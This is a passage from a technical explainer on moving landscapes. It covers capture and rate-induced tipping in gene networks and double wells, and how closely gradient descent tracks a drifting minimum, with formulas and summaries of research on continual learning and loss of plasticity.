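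In a *geometrical capture*, the boundary between basins moves past the system, with no need for a bifurcation. A ball at $-0.1$ on the level surface is rolling left, towards $-1$. If $h$ now jumps to 0.2, the ridge shifts from 0 to about $-0.21$ and the ball turns round, although both valleys exist throughout. In the toggle switch, Verd and colleagues raised $b$ alone, which made X harder to repress and shrank the basin with high Y. One captured system crossed its own earlier path, which is impossible on a fixed surface because only one path leads on from each position.

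Both kinds of capture require the boundary to move faster than the system moves away from it. Verd and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. It leaves out noise, and systems with more than two variables may behave in other ways.

### Gap genes in the fly embryo

Gap genes are active in broad bands along the early fly embryo and begin its division into segments. In *The Drosophila Gap Gene Network Is Composed of Two Parallel Toggle Switches*, Papatsenko and Levine (2011) modelled them as two toggle switches, each a pair of mutually repressing genes controlled by proteins from the mother according to position. Those proteins, Bicoid and Caudal, fade while the bands are forming, so the landscape in each nucleus changes during the decision.

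Verd, Crombach and Jaeger (2017), in *Dynamic Maternal Gradients Control Timing and Shift-Rates for Drosophila Gap Gene Expression*, fitted a model of four gap genes to measured protein levels. They froze the maternal inputs at ten moments and located the resting states in each nucleus. Positions are percentages of the distance from head to tail:

- Between 35% and 40%, the rear border of a band of the protein Giant forms by pursuit. The attractor drops to lower levels of Giant, and drops earlier in nuclei further back.
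- Between 41% and 45%, where bands of Hunchback and Krüppel meet, new attractors appear late and cause topological captures.
- Between 46% and 52%, a moving saddle drags a boundary over the trajectories, so the captures are geometrical.
- Behind 52%, each nucleus has one attractor, which it approaches in a spiral and never reaches. This pursuit turns the genes on in sequence, and the bands move towards the head.

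None of these borders comes from a transition, the kind that a study of resting states alone would find.

When the team held the maternal proteins at their early levels, captures could not occur. The bands still appeared in the right order and in roughly the right places, but the front borders were too abrupt and the rear bands moved too far. The landscape's movement therefore affects how smooth the borders are and when the bands stop more than it affects the basic pattern.

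These categories describe a fitted model, since nobody has observed an attractor in a nucleus. Of 200 fits, only three reproduced the moving bands well enough. Verd and colleagues analysed one in detail, and the other two varied more but had the same division at 52%. An earlier model with fixed Bicoid had attributed the moving bands to a different geometry. The role of Caudal is also uncertain. The 2017 analysis links its disappearance to the slowing of the rear bands, but *A damped oscillator imposes temporal order on posterior gap gene expression* (Verd, Clark and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations and experiments in which the rate of movement did not depend on maternal Caudal levels.

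### Which of these happen in training?

Pursuit also applies to neural networks. When a trainer gradually adds the hard example to the four-target problem, the bottom of the bowl moves from 2 to 3 and gradient descent follows it. The mathematics is the same as for the ball, except that gradient descent moves in steps rather than continuously.

The best candidate for transitions comes from *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025). L2 regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Near a critical penalty strength, a small two-layer network has two competing minima, one that fits the data and one with all weights at zero. When the strength changed gradually, a network stayed in the minimum that fits the data for longer than networks that started afresh at each strength. This is essentially the double well, although only the penalty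 changes, not the data or targets.

Hysteresis alone is weaker evidence. *Force without transmission* (2026) reports an experiment with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. As the experimenters scaled these connections down, the network's internal representations collapsed into very few independent directions at a scale of 0.02 to 0.03. When they scaled the connections back up, the representations recovered only at 0.25 or higher in all 18 cases. That looks like the tilted ball, but fully restoring the connections at once raised the gradient on some weights by a factor of about ten million before any training step. The collapsed networks may therefore have been stuck on nearly flat ground rather than in a second valley. The paper also acknowledges that lost training time may explain part of the gap.

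*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) claims that direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, shows hysteresis. A setting called $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Models trained for 200 steps at $\beta = 0.01$ averaged $+0.29$ on a logic measure, while models trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged $-0.12$. The second group trained for twice as long, so the comparison can't separate the effect of starting at a higher $\beta$ from that of extra training. Each group also had only five runs.

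In other networks, the earlier surface has no lasting effect. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) describes networks that reconstruct a flame from laser measurements. When the experimenters changed a regularisation weight halfway through training, from a much lower or much higher value, the networks soon behaved as if they had trained at the new value from the start.

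A learner can also keep a trace of its path without changing basins. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks that had different early training but finished training under the same conditions behaved similarly, though their internal representations still differed according to their history. One explanation is that many internal solutions serve the final objective about equally well, so which one a network reaches depends on its path. On a landscape, these solutions could lie along a flat valley floor. The paper does not call this hysteresis, because the word can imply a repeatable loop.

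Captures remain analogies for now, though they are mathematically possible, since new data can create a minimum or move a ridge past a network while it is descending. To demonstrate one, an experimenter would have to show that the same saved weights descend to different basins on the surfaces before and after the change. Large networks commonly have flat directions, which make it difficult to tell whether two end points lie in different basins.

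### Is a moving surface just a fixed one with time added?

A mathematician might object that none of this requires a moving surface. Treat time as an extra coordinate $\tau$, and the ball obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + h(\tau), \qquad \frac{d\tau}{dt} = 1.$$

This rule of motion never changes. Paths in the enlarged space don't cross themselves, and no boundary has to move across anything. The objection is correct but limited.

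The enlarged system has no resting points because $\tau$ never stops increasing. Minima and basins both depend on where the motion comes to rest, so the terms lose their usual meaning. The motion also isn't steepest descent on any surface, because $\tau$ affects the rate of $x$ but $x$ doesn't affect the rate of $\tau$, which breaks the same symmetry condition that most gene networks fail. The function $-\tau$ does fall along every path, but its slope is constant, so it has no valleys and gives no information about where $x$ will go.

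One can still draw $V(x;h(\tau))$ as a single fixed surface with time as an axis, and Waddington's drawing can be read that way. But such a drawing shows only one schedule, as Dechert and colleagues point out. They criticise a well-known picture of the Earth's future in which a ball reaches a fork labelled "Human Emissions". Different emissions would change the surface itself, so each emissions scenario needs its own drawing.

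Resting points return if the schedule settles down. *Compactification for Asymptotically Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (2020) replaces time with a coordinate that runs from $-1$ in the infinite past to 1 in the infinite future. The two ends contain the frozen systems from before and after the change. If a tilt comes and goes, both ends contain the level double well, and the question is whether the path that leaves the left valley at $-1$ arrives at the left or the right valley at 1. Basins can be defined again, but they depend on the starting time and the whole schedule as well as the starting position. The method doesn't apply to a stream of tasks that never settles.

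When the learner moves the surface, the useful coordinate to add is $u$, the copy of the learner's parameters that shapes the surface. In the example where predictions raise their own targets, the pair $(w,u)$ comes to rest at $w = u = 6$.

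## How closely can gradient descent follow a moving minimum?

A learner in pursuit of a minimum stays in its basin but doesn't catch up while the minimum keeps moving. Each gradient step moves the learner toward the minimum's current position, and then the minimum moves again. The distance between the learner and the minimum is the tracking lag, which has an exact formula for a quadratic loss.

### The lag on a bowl

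Let the surface at step $t$ be $\tfrac{a}{2}(w-m_t)^2$, where $a$ is the curvature and the minimum $m_t$ moves by $d$ at every step. Write $r$ for the learning rate and $e_t = m_t - w_t$ for the lag. One step of gradient descent closes a fraction $ra$ of the gap, and then the minimum's movement adds $d$:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-ra)\,e_t + d.$$

The lag stops changing when the two effects cancel, at

$$e = \frac{d}{ra}.$$

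As long as $ra$ is between 0 and 2, wherever the learner starts, it eventually sits where the minimum was $1/(ra)$ steps ago.

The learner lags most in flat directions. With a learning rate of $r = 0.1$ and a minimum that moves $d = 0.001$ per step, the lag is 0.01 in a direction of curvature 1, but it is 1 in a direction of curvature 0.01, where the learner is 1,000 steps behind. The extra loss, $\tfrac{1}{2}ae^2 = d^2/(2ar^2)$, is also larger in flatter directions. If the minimum moves at the same speed in both, a direction that is 100 times flatter adds 100 times as much loss. A larger learning rate reduces the lag in every direction, but gradient descent is stable only if $ra$ stays below 2 in the steepest one. If the steepest curvature is 100 times the flattest, the lag in the flattest direction exceeds $50d$ at every stable learning rate.

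### Lag against noise

Large steps also amplify batch noise. Suppose each gradient carries independent noise with variance $s^2$. The noise scatters the learner around its average path, and the variance $v$ of that scatter settles where $v = (1-ra)^2v + r^2s^2$. When $ra$ is small, this gives $v \approx rs^2/(2a)$. The expected squared distance from the minimum is then

$$E(r) \approx \frac{d^2}{r^2a^2} + \frac{r s^2}{2a}.$$

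The first term falls as $r$ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best learning rate:

$$r^3 = \frac{4d^2}{a s^2}.$$

With $a = 1$, $s = 1$ and $d = 0.001$, the best rate is about 0.016.

| Learning rate | Squared lag | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1.0005 |
| 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.0425 |
| 0.016 | 0.0039 | 0.0080 | 0.0119 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.0501 |

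At the best rate, noise contributes twice as much error as squared lag. Setting the rate too low by a given factor is worse than setting it too high by that factor, because squared lag grows with $1/r^2$ while noise grows only with $r$. Because of the cube root, the best rate is also fairly insensitive to the speed of the minimum. If the minimum moves eight times faster, the best rate is only four times larger.

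*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) extends this law beyond a single bowl, proving a bound with the same two terms for any sequence of surfaces whose curvature stays above some positive value $\mu$ in every direction. The best learning rate under this bound is $(2\Delta^2/\mu\sigma^2)^{1/3}$, where $\Delta$ bounds the typical movement per step and $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise. This differs from the formula above only by a constant factor. When drift is large relative to noise, the formula gives a larger rate than is safe, and the best choice is roughly the largest stable rate, as it would be with no noise.

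### Why the learning rate should not decay to zero

On a fixed surface, $d$ is zero and only the noise term is left, so a smaller learning rate is always better in the end. *Error Lower Bounds of Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) restates the standard result that SGD with decaying steps converges to the minimum on surfaces with positive curvature everywhere.

The same schedule fails on a moving surface. Take $a = 1$ and a learning rate of $1/t$ at step $t$. The learner's position is then exactly the average of all the minima so far, apart from noise. If the minimum has stayed put, averaging is ideal because it cancels the noise. If it has moved steadily, the average lies halfway back along its path. At $d = 0.001$, the lag after 10,000 steps is 5, against 0.063 at the best constant rate, and it is still growing. (A curriculum that is still changing the surface when the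 learning rate runs out has the same problem.)

It does help to decay the learning rate somewhat, as Cutler and colleagues do by lowering it in stages, each time to the midpoint between the current rate and the best constant rate. The large early steps quickly cover the initial distance to the minimum, and the smaller later steps reduce the noise. When drift is small relative to noise, this schedule reaches the lowest achievable error sooner than using the best constant rate from the start.

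### A minimum that wanders

So far the minimum has moved in one direction. Suppose instead that each move is random, with mean zero and variance $d^2$, independent of earlier moves. Many of the moves now cancel, so after $n$ steps the minimum is typically $d\sqrt{n}$ from where it started, rather than $dn$. The squared error becomes

$$E(r) \approx \frac{d^2}{2ra} + \frac{rs^2}{2a},$$

and the best rate is $r = d/s$, whatever the curvature. With the same numbers as before, that is 0.001 instead of 0.016, and the error is 0.001 instead of 0.012. A learner that assumes steady drift would chase a wandering minimum far too eagerly. The size of each move is therefore not enough to choose a learning rate, because the best rate also depends on whether successive moves point the same way.

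Simulations by Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, show the trade-off between lag and noise. The minimum moved by 0.01 per step in 100 dimensions. At the lowest noise setting, plain SGD had squared errors of 1.036, 0.288 and 0.528 at learning rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. They describe the movement as a random walk, but the errors fit steady drift much better. With curvature 1 and a noise variance of 0.1 in each direction, the steady-drift formula gives about 1.05, 0.30 and 0.54, while the random-walk formula gives 0.06, 0.26 and 0.53. The simulated minimum seems to have kept moving in nearly the same direction.

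Sahu and colleagues mainly wanted to test momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one. They prove that in the worst case momentum prolongs the lag after a change, because old gradients keep pushing the learner towards the old minimum. At a learning rate of 0.10, adding momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ raised the error in their simulations from about 0.53 to 5.2. But momentum also multiplies the effective learning rate by about $1/(1-\beta)$, here 10. When the learning rate was cut to 0.01 to compensate, the error was about 0.50, close to that of plain SGD at 0.10. Much of the increase therefore came from steps that were too large.

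### Dynamic regret

Lag describes one bowl with one kind of movement. To compare methods on any sequence of surfaces $f_1, \dots, f_T$, researchers add up the extra loss at every step:

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f_t(w_t) - f_t(m_t)\big).$$

This section compares the learner with an oracle that always sits at the current minimum. An older measure, static regret, compares the learner with the best single point for the whole run, which can be a very lenient standard. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example in which the loss is $x^2$ for the first half of a run of $T$ steps and $x^2 - 2x$ for the second, so the minimum jumps from 0 to 1. The best single point is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which is not the minimum in either half, and its total loss is $T/4$ higher than the oracle's.

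A bound on dynamic regret has to depend on how much the surface moves. One measure is path length, the total distance the minimum travels, which is $dT$ under steady drift. Cutler and colleagues recount a result that the regret of gradient descent is at most a constant times one plus the path length, if the gradients are exact and the curvature stays above a positive value.

Besbes and colleagues use a different measure, the variation budget $V_T$. At each step they take the largest change in the surface's height at any point, and they add these changes up over the run. Rare large jumps and constant small shifts can use the same budget. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, no method can guarantee that its average regret shrinks to zero. A minimum that moves back and forth forever at constant speed falls in this class, so the permanent error in the bowl example isn't peculiar to gradient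 descent. (A method that knows the pattern of movement can do better by extrapolating. Kalman filters, for example, estimate a changing state from an assumed model of how it changes.)

If the budget grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret can shrink to zero, though not as fast as on a fixed surface. With noisy gradients and positive curvature, the best achievable total regret grows like $\log T$ on a fixed surface and like $\sqrt{V_T T}$ on a changing one. Ignoring constants, these are about 9 and 100 for a budget of 1 and 10,000 steps.

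Besbes and colleagues analyse a remedy in which the learning algorithm restarts at regular intervals. The learner can keep its position, but it discards older data and resets any decaying learning rate. Longer intervals allow more averaging but use older data, and the best length depends on $V_T$. A learner rarely knows $V_T$ in advance, but *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) proves that a method can achieve the best growth rate without it, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner sees only noisy values of the loss.

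### When should a learner keep training on old tasks?

In continual learning, the minimum usually jumps when a new task arrives and then stays fixed for a while. A learner can train on the current task alone or on old data as well. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) work out which is better on a series of quadratic losses. They judge a learner only by its loss on the current task while that task lasts.

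Their retaining learner trains on data from all tasks so far and carries its parameters forward. Their adapting learner trains only on the current task and resets its parameters at each switch. The retaining learner starts closer to its resting point, but that point is a compromise between tasks. The adapting learner pays more at the start and ends up nearer the current minimum. If the compromise costs anything on average, there is a critical task duration beyond which adapting wins:

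$$N = \frac{\text{extra start-up loss of the adapting learner}}{\text{extra loss per step at the retaining learner's resting point}}.$$

For example, suppose the current minimum is at 2, the compromise is at 1, and the adapting learner restarts from 0. With curvature 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the adapting learner accumulates a loss of about 10.5 as it approaches the minimum. The retaining learner stays at the compromise and has a loss of 0.5 at every step. Adapting therefore gives a lower total loss if the task lasts more than about 21 steps.

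When the task minima follow a random walk, Lanzillota and colleagues find that after many tasks, the critical duration doesn't depend on the size of the drift. The squared distance from the restart point to the latest minimum grows with the number of tasks, and the squared distance from the average of all past minima to the latest one is about a third as large. Larger drift raises both by the same factor, so their ratio, and therefore the critical duration, stays the same. With curvature 1 in every direction and a learning rate of 0.01, the critical duration is about 150 steps. A smaller learning rate favours retention over adapting because it slows every restart.

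Noise also affects the comparison, because tasks whose gradients point in different directions add noise to joint training. This noise rises with the learning rate and falls as the batch size grows. In the limit of many tasks, however, the critical duration for the random walk doesn't depend on batch size.

There is also a middle option, which is to train on only the last $W$ tasks. A long window moves the resting point less at each switch, but leaves it further from the current minimum. The best window depends on how the minima move:

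- If the minima stay within a bounded region, the learner should keep everything.
- If they drift steadily in one direction, it should keep only the current task.
- If they follow a random walk, some finite window is best. In the simulations, it shrank from 173 tasks to 17, 2 and 1 as task length rose from 1 step to 10, 100 and 1,000.

Tests on neural networks broadly agree. On CLEAR, a set of photographs whose content changes gradually from 2004 to 2014, the retaining learner averaged 68% accuracy and the adapting learner 47%. The gap narrowed from 22 to about 10 percentage points when each task lasted four times as long. On a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, the adapting learner did better, with 47% accuracy to the retaining learner's 43%.

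The adapting learner is a weak baseline, though, because it resets its parameters for each task, while ordinary gradient descent would carry them over. Lanzillota and colleagues show that carrying them over changes the start-up loss but not the resting point, and they leave a full comparison on the neural-network benchmarks to future work. Some of the advantage on CLEAR may therefore come from keeping the parameters rather than the old data.

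They also don't claim that adapting is better when old tasks still matter. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (Shah, Arya and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case with a single adjustable parameter that controls the trade-off between current performance and forgetting. Its guarantees depend on how much the loss varies between tasks.

### Which assumptions fail for deep networks?

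The formulas assume a single minimum and positive curvature in every direction. A deep network's loss surface meets neither condition, and the minimum a learner is following can disappear, which leaves the lag undefined.

Flat directions are a problem even when the minimum persists, because $d/(ra)$ grows without limit as $a$ approaches zero. *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods* (2020) avoids this by adding a small artificial curvature that pulls the learner towards a fixed point. The resulting guarantee bounds the size of the gradient, not the distance to a minimum, and the bound grows with the square root of the drift. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) also measures regret by how far the learner is from a point with zero gradient, which still makes sense on surfaces with many minima.

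Distance between parameters can also be misleading. If two hidden units in a network swap all their weights, the parameters change but the output doesn't. Sahu and colleagues therefore compared predictions instead of weights when they had one small network track another whose weights kept changing.

The best learning rate also depends on $a$, $d$ and $s$, which a trainer rarely knows. In a deep network, curvature differs greatly between directions and changes as the learner moves, so a single learning rate can be too small for some directions and too large for others. Sahu and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that their proofs extend to weaker conditions, such as curvature that is positive only near the minimum.

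## When does a landscape move too fast to follow?

On a bowl-shaped surface, doubling the minimum's speed only doubles the learner's distance behind it. On a surface with several basins, a learner that falls far enough behind can end up across a ridge from the minimum it was following. It then descends into a different basin and stays there even if the surface later stops moving.

### Critical levels and critical rates

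In *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues sort sudden changes of state by cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the resting state disappears or loses stability, as when a growing tilt removes the left valley of the double well. In noise-induced tipping, random kicks carry the system out of its valley. In rate-induced tipping, the resting state moves continuously and the system fails to track it. These causes can combine.

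*Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2023) distinguishes bifurcations, which have a critical level, from rate-induced tipping, which has a critical rate. At a bifurcation, a system tips once its surroundings pass the critical level, however slowly they change. In rate-induced tipping, the resting state can stay stable at every level along the way, and the system loses it only if the surroundings change too fast. If the state stays stable throughout, the system is guaranteed to follow it when the change is slow enough, so repeating the same change more slowly is a good first test of which kind of tipping has occurred.

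Rate-induced tipping can be temporary. Wieczorek and colleagues mention a class of nerve cells that adjust to a slow rise in applied voltage, even to a very high level, but fire when the voltage rises fast enough. A system like this makes a large excursion and then returns to its original state. This requires at least two dimensions, because a one-dimensional system that tips ends up in another valley.

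### The sliding double well

Suppose the level double well, $V(x) = \tfrac{1}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$, slides to the right at speed $v$. At time $t$, the valleys are at $vt-1$ and $vt+1$, with the ridge between them at $vt$. The surface never changes shape, so every snapshot has the same two valleys. A ball starts at the bottom of the right-hand valley.

Let $y = x - vt$ be the ball's position relative to the moving surface. Then

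$$\frac{dy}{dt} = y - y^3 - v.$$

In the moving frame, this is the equation for a ball on a stationary double well with a tilt of $-v$, so speed acts as a tilt to the left. The fold that removed a valley at a tilt of 0.385 now removes the right-hand valley at a speed of 0.385, and a ball in that valley can follow it only at lower speeds.

| Speed | Lag behind the right-hand valley | Climb from the ball to the ridge, in the moving frame |
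|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | no resting point | none |

At $v = 0.2$, the ball follows at a steady distance of about 0.12. The formula for a bowl, speed divided by curvature, gives 0.1. Above $v = 0.385$, the ball falls further and further behind, crosses the ridge and settles in the left-hand valley, even though the right-hand valley is as deep as before.

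The steepest slope between the valley floor and the ridge is 0.385. The ball's speed equals the slope beneath it, so 0.385 is also its top speed on that stretch. The steepest point is 0.42 behind the valley floor. Once the ball falls further behind than that, the slope beneath it becomes gentler as it lags, so it falls behind more and more quickly.

A ball in the left-hand valley never tips while the surface slides to the right. It trails on the outer wall, which gets steeper without limit, so some point on the wall is always steep enough to carry the ball at the surface's speed. (If the surface slides left, the two balls swap roles.) A quadratic bowl has such walls on both sides, so a ball in it lags but never tips. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, removes this protection by capping the size of each step. If the minimum moves further per step than the cap allows, the learner keeps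 falling further behind even in a bowl, although it catches up once the minimum stops.

Measurements at the valley floor can easily lead to an overestimate of the safe speed. Ashwin and colleagues start with a linear model, in which the pull towards the resting state grows in proportion to the lag and the system tips when the lag reaches a fixed "tipping radius". The double well has a curvature of 2 at the valley floor and a ridge at distance 1. Using that distance as the tipping radius gives a critical speed of 2, which is about five times too high because the pull weakens well before the ridge. In a similar example with one valley and one ridge, Ashwin and colleagues find that the radius that gives the correct critical speed is a quarter of the distance to the ridge.

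Noise lowers the safe speed further. At $v = 0.2$, the climb to the ridge is a third as high in the moving frame as on the stationary surface, so a smaller kick can tip the ball. *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2018) derives an approximation for the probability that noise tips a system moving just below its critical speed.

Slower recovery from small disturbances might be a warning sign that the landscape is nearing the critical speed. The curvature at the ball's position falls from 2 at rest to about 1.3 at $v = 0.2$ and to zero at the critical speed, so the ball recovers more and more slowly. Ritchie and Sieber note that the usual statistical signs of slow recovery, rising variance and rising correlation between successive readings, appear in a standard model of rate-induced tipping. But Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman early warning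 signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping*, found these signs unreliable because they rose both in simulated runs that tipped and in runs that did not.

### The length of the slide and the size of the step

Real changes usually stop, and a change that covers a short distance can be safe at any speed. If the double well jumps to the right all at once by less than 1, a ball at the bottom of the right-hand valley stays in that valley's basin. A slower slide gives the ball time to follow, so the surface must travel farther before the ridge reaches the ball, about 2.5 units at a speed of 0.5 and about 6.9 at 0.4. At a speed of 0.385 or below, the ridge never reaches the ball, however far the surface travels.

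Wieczorek and colleagues generalise the jump test as "threshold instability". A path has this instability if its resting state at one stage would lie on or beyond the basin boundary of a later stage. Some timing of the change will then make the system tip. A path without this instability is safe at all speeds in one dimension, but may not be in higher dimensions.

Smooth schedules, which speed up and then slow down, have a slightly higher speed limit than a steady slide. Ritchie and Sieber give a formula for the difference when the change is long and gentle. For a double well that moves 10 units along an S-shaped schedule, the formula gives a critical peak speed of about 0.42. As the distance increases, the limit falls towards 0.385.

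Gradient descent follows the same mathematics in steps. With learning rate $r$ and a surface that moves by $d$ per step,

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + r\,(y_t - y_t^3) - d.$$

The ball has a resting point on the right only if $d$ is at most $0.385r$. At a learning rate of 0.1, it can follow a surface that moves 0.038 per step, and at 0.01 it can follow only 0.0038. A routine cut of the learning rate by a factor of ten, halfway through a curriculum, could therefore tip a learner that had been keeping up comfortably. (Raising the rate helps only while the steps themselves remain stable.)

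The minimum can also move quickly when the data changes slowly. As Ashwin and colleagues point out, the resting state's speed is what matters, and a resting state that is sensitive to its surroundings can move a long way after a small change. A minimum is sensitive in this way along flat directions of the loss surface. Where the curvature is 0.01, a change in the data that adds a slope of 0.001 shifts the minimum by 0.1.

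Tipping can also leave a learner better off. If a surface slides right fast enough and far enough, every ball ends up in the left-hand valley, wherever it started, and that valley may be the better of the two. Fattahi, Josz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Absence of Spurious Local Trajectories in Time-varying Nonconvex Optimization*, prove that changing data can make descent from any local minimum converge gradually to the path of the global one. *Time-variation in online nonconvex optimization enables escaping from spurious local minima* (2019) gives sufficient conditions for this to happen from every starting point. Both results apply to optimisation problems with suitable structure, and they don't establish that a typical training run meets the conditions.

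### When the speed of a signal changes a cell's fate

*Speed-Dependent Cellular Decision Making in Nonequilibrium Genetic Circuits* (Nené, Garcia-Ojalvo and Zaikin, 2012) simulates a gene circuit in which the speed of signalling affects the outcome. The mechanism differs from rate-induced tipping, although the circuit looks like a biological case of it.

The circuit is a toggle switch, and each of its two genes responds to its own external signal. Both signals rise to the same final level, but one reaches it sooner. At the start the cell has one stable state, and at the end it has two, each with one gene high and the other low. Because the circuit and the final signals are symmetric, only the temporary difference between the signals as they rise favours one fate over the other.

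Nené and colleagues ran the noisy model 1,000 times to get a distribution of outcomes, then varied the speed of the signals while keeping them on the same path. When the signals rose slowly, most cells took the fate favoured by the faster signal. With faster rises, the proportion fell towards one half. A larger temporary difference between the signals strengthened the bias. More noise weakened it, as did a larger gap in speed between the fast reactions that activate the proteins and the slow production of new protein. Nené and Zaikin (2012), in *Interplay between Path and Speed in Decision Making*, report that speed and noise also affect which signals a network of ten such proteins can distinguish.

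A one-dimensional version shows why. Let

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx - x^3 + h,$$

where $k$ rises from $-1$ to 1 and $h$ is a small push to the right that is present only while the signals differ. The cell starts at 0, in the single valley. If there were no push, that valley would turn into a ridge at $k=0$, with a new valley on either side.

A cell near 0 doesn't leave at once, because the ground there is almost flat. Physicists call this a delayed bifurcation. Ashcroft and Galla (2013), in *Pattern formation in individual-based systems with time-varying parameters*, calculate this delay in a simple model with noise. The distance the parameter travels past the bifurcation before the system moves grows roughly with the square root of the sweep speed. In a fast sweep, the cell is therefore still near the middle when the two signals become equal, and noise strongly affects where it goes. The push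 also has less time to act. If the sweep is four times faster, the push moves the cell about a quarter as far, while the spread caused by noise shrinks only by about half.

With the push, one valley runs unbroken from the starting state to the favoured fate, so a fast sweep makes the cell lag behind a moving valley. Lag alone never takes the cell to the other fate, because the velocity at $x=0$ is $h$, which is never negative. Without noise, every cell therefore ends on the right at every speed. In the sliding double well, by contrast, the ball changes valleys once the speed passes a definite limit, without any noise and without any new valley appearing. Nené and colleagues attribute their result to bifurcation delay.

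The same delay can occur in training. As a network trains, the curvature at a minimum often rises until steps of a fixed size begin to overshoot. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) models small deviations from the minimum, which shrink before that threshold and grow after it. In its linear theory, they shrink by about 5% per step, so 100 steps reduce them almost 200-fold, and they must grow back before the instability becomes visible. The paper tests the theory in a network by imposing the sweep through the threshold. Here too, the learner leaves because the minimum loses its stability under the update rule, and the speed of the change affects only the timing.

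### Networks in a gradually changing world

The most relevant training experiments concern loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks after long training on earlier ones. Researchers usually study it by switching tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, asked how much of the decline is caused by the abrupt switches.

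The experiments used four kinds of task. Two test whether a network can still fit its training data. In the first, every image gets a random label, which changes with each task. The second replaces images and labels with random strings of letters. The other two test performance on new examples. One scrambles the pixels of handwritten characters in a new order for each task. The other uses a cipher in which each output letter depends on two neighbouring input letters, and the key changes with each task. The models were a four-layer network for the simplest images, an 11-million-parameter image network for harder ones, and one block of a pre-trained language model for text.

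Liu and Mou made the changes gradual in three ways:

- *Output interpolation* keeps the images and changes the labels. The old label fades until the target gives every class equal probability, and then the new label gains weight.
- *Input interpolation* averages each image's old and new pixel arrangements, with a growing share for the new one.
- *Task sampling* mixes examples from the two tasks and gradually raises the proportion from the new task. It doesn't require the examples to correspond, so it also suits text.

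The standard version divided each transition into 50 steps. With abrupt changes, the four-layer network's training accuracy on randomly labelled digits fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. It declined only slightly with output interpolation, and only after task 35. On the cipher, the score on new examples fell to 20% after 50 abrupt tasks, while task sampling kept it high. On scrambled pixels, the difference was small, and even the abrupt version lost only about 10% over 100 tasks. Gradual change matched or beat the best of four existing remedies on most benchmarks.

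Liu and Mou also varied the step size on the digits and the cipher. When tasks changed in one jump, accuracy dropped sharply after 20 tasks on the digits and 12 on the cipher. Splitting the transition into two steps helped somewhat, and smaller steps helped more. With 50 steps, accuracy remained nearly perfect throughout that test. Finer transitions also left the networks with lower maximum curvature and fewer inactive units.

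### What the basin lemmas prove

Liu and Mou's explanation is that an abrupt change traps the network in a poor minimum of the landscape, while a gradual change lets it stay in the basin of its original minimum as that basin moves. They prove a version of the claim about gradual change.

The proof assumes that the gradient of the starting surface $f$ does not change too abruptly from place to place, and that the curvature exceeds some positive value everywhere within a distance $R$ of the minimum $m$. Gradient descent that starts inside this region with a small enough learning rate stays inside it and converges to $m$.

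Each small change then turns the surface into

$$g(w) = f(Ww),$$

where $W$ is an invertible matrix close to the identity, which leaves every point where it is. In other words, the change slightly stretches or turns the whole surface. If $\epsilon$ measures the size of the change, the new surface still has a basin, with a guaranteed radius of at least $R(1-\epsilon)$. The minimum moves by at most $\epsilon$ times its distance from the origin.

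Suppose that $R = 1$, the minimum is 9.5 from the origin and $\epsilon = 0.05$. The minimum then moves by at most 0.475. If the learner was within 0.475 of the old minimum, it is now within 0.95 of the new one, which is the new guaranteed radius. It therefore converges to the new minimum, and the same argument can be applied to the next change. Because the guaranteed radius shrinks each time, later changes may have to be smaller.

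This guarantees tracking under slow change. It would also hold on a quadratic bowl, where tipping is impossible, so it gives no evidence that fast change causes tipping. The form $f(Ww)$ also rules out any bifurcation, since stretching and turning a surface can't create or remove a minimum.

The experiments don't fit that form well. Stretching a surface doesn't change the height of its minima, but output interpolation does. With ten classes and the usual classification loss, the lowest possible loss rises from zero to about 2.3 halfway through each transition, where the targets are uniform, and then falls back to zero. The halfway surface is the same in every transition, whatever the labels, and its best solution is a network that gives the same output for every input. Some of the benefit may come from these repeated returns to a neutral output, which would make the method a mild form of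 resetting. Task sampling also helped, though it has no such halfway point, so resetting can't be the whole explanation. Liu and Mou trained with Adam, which adapts its step sizes, whereas the proof covers plain gradient descent. They acknowledge that their assumptions about curvature may fail on real tasks.

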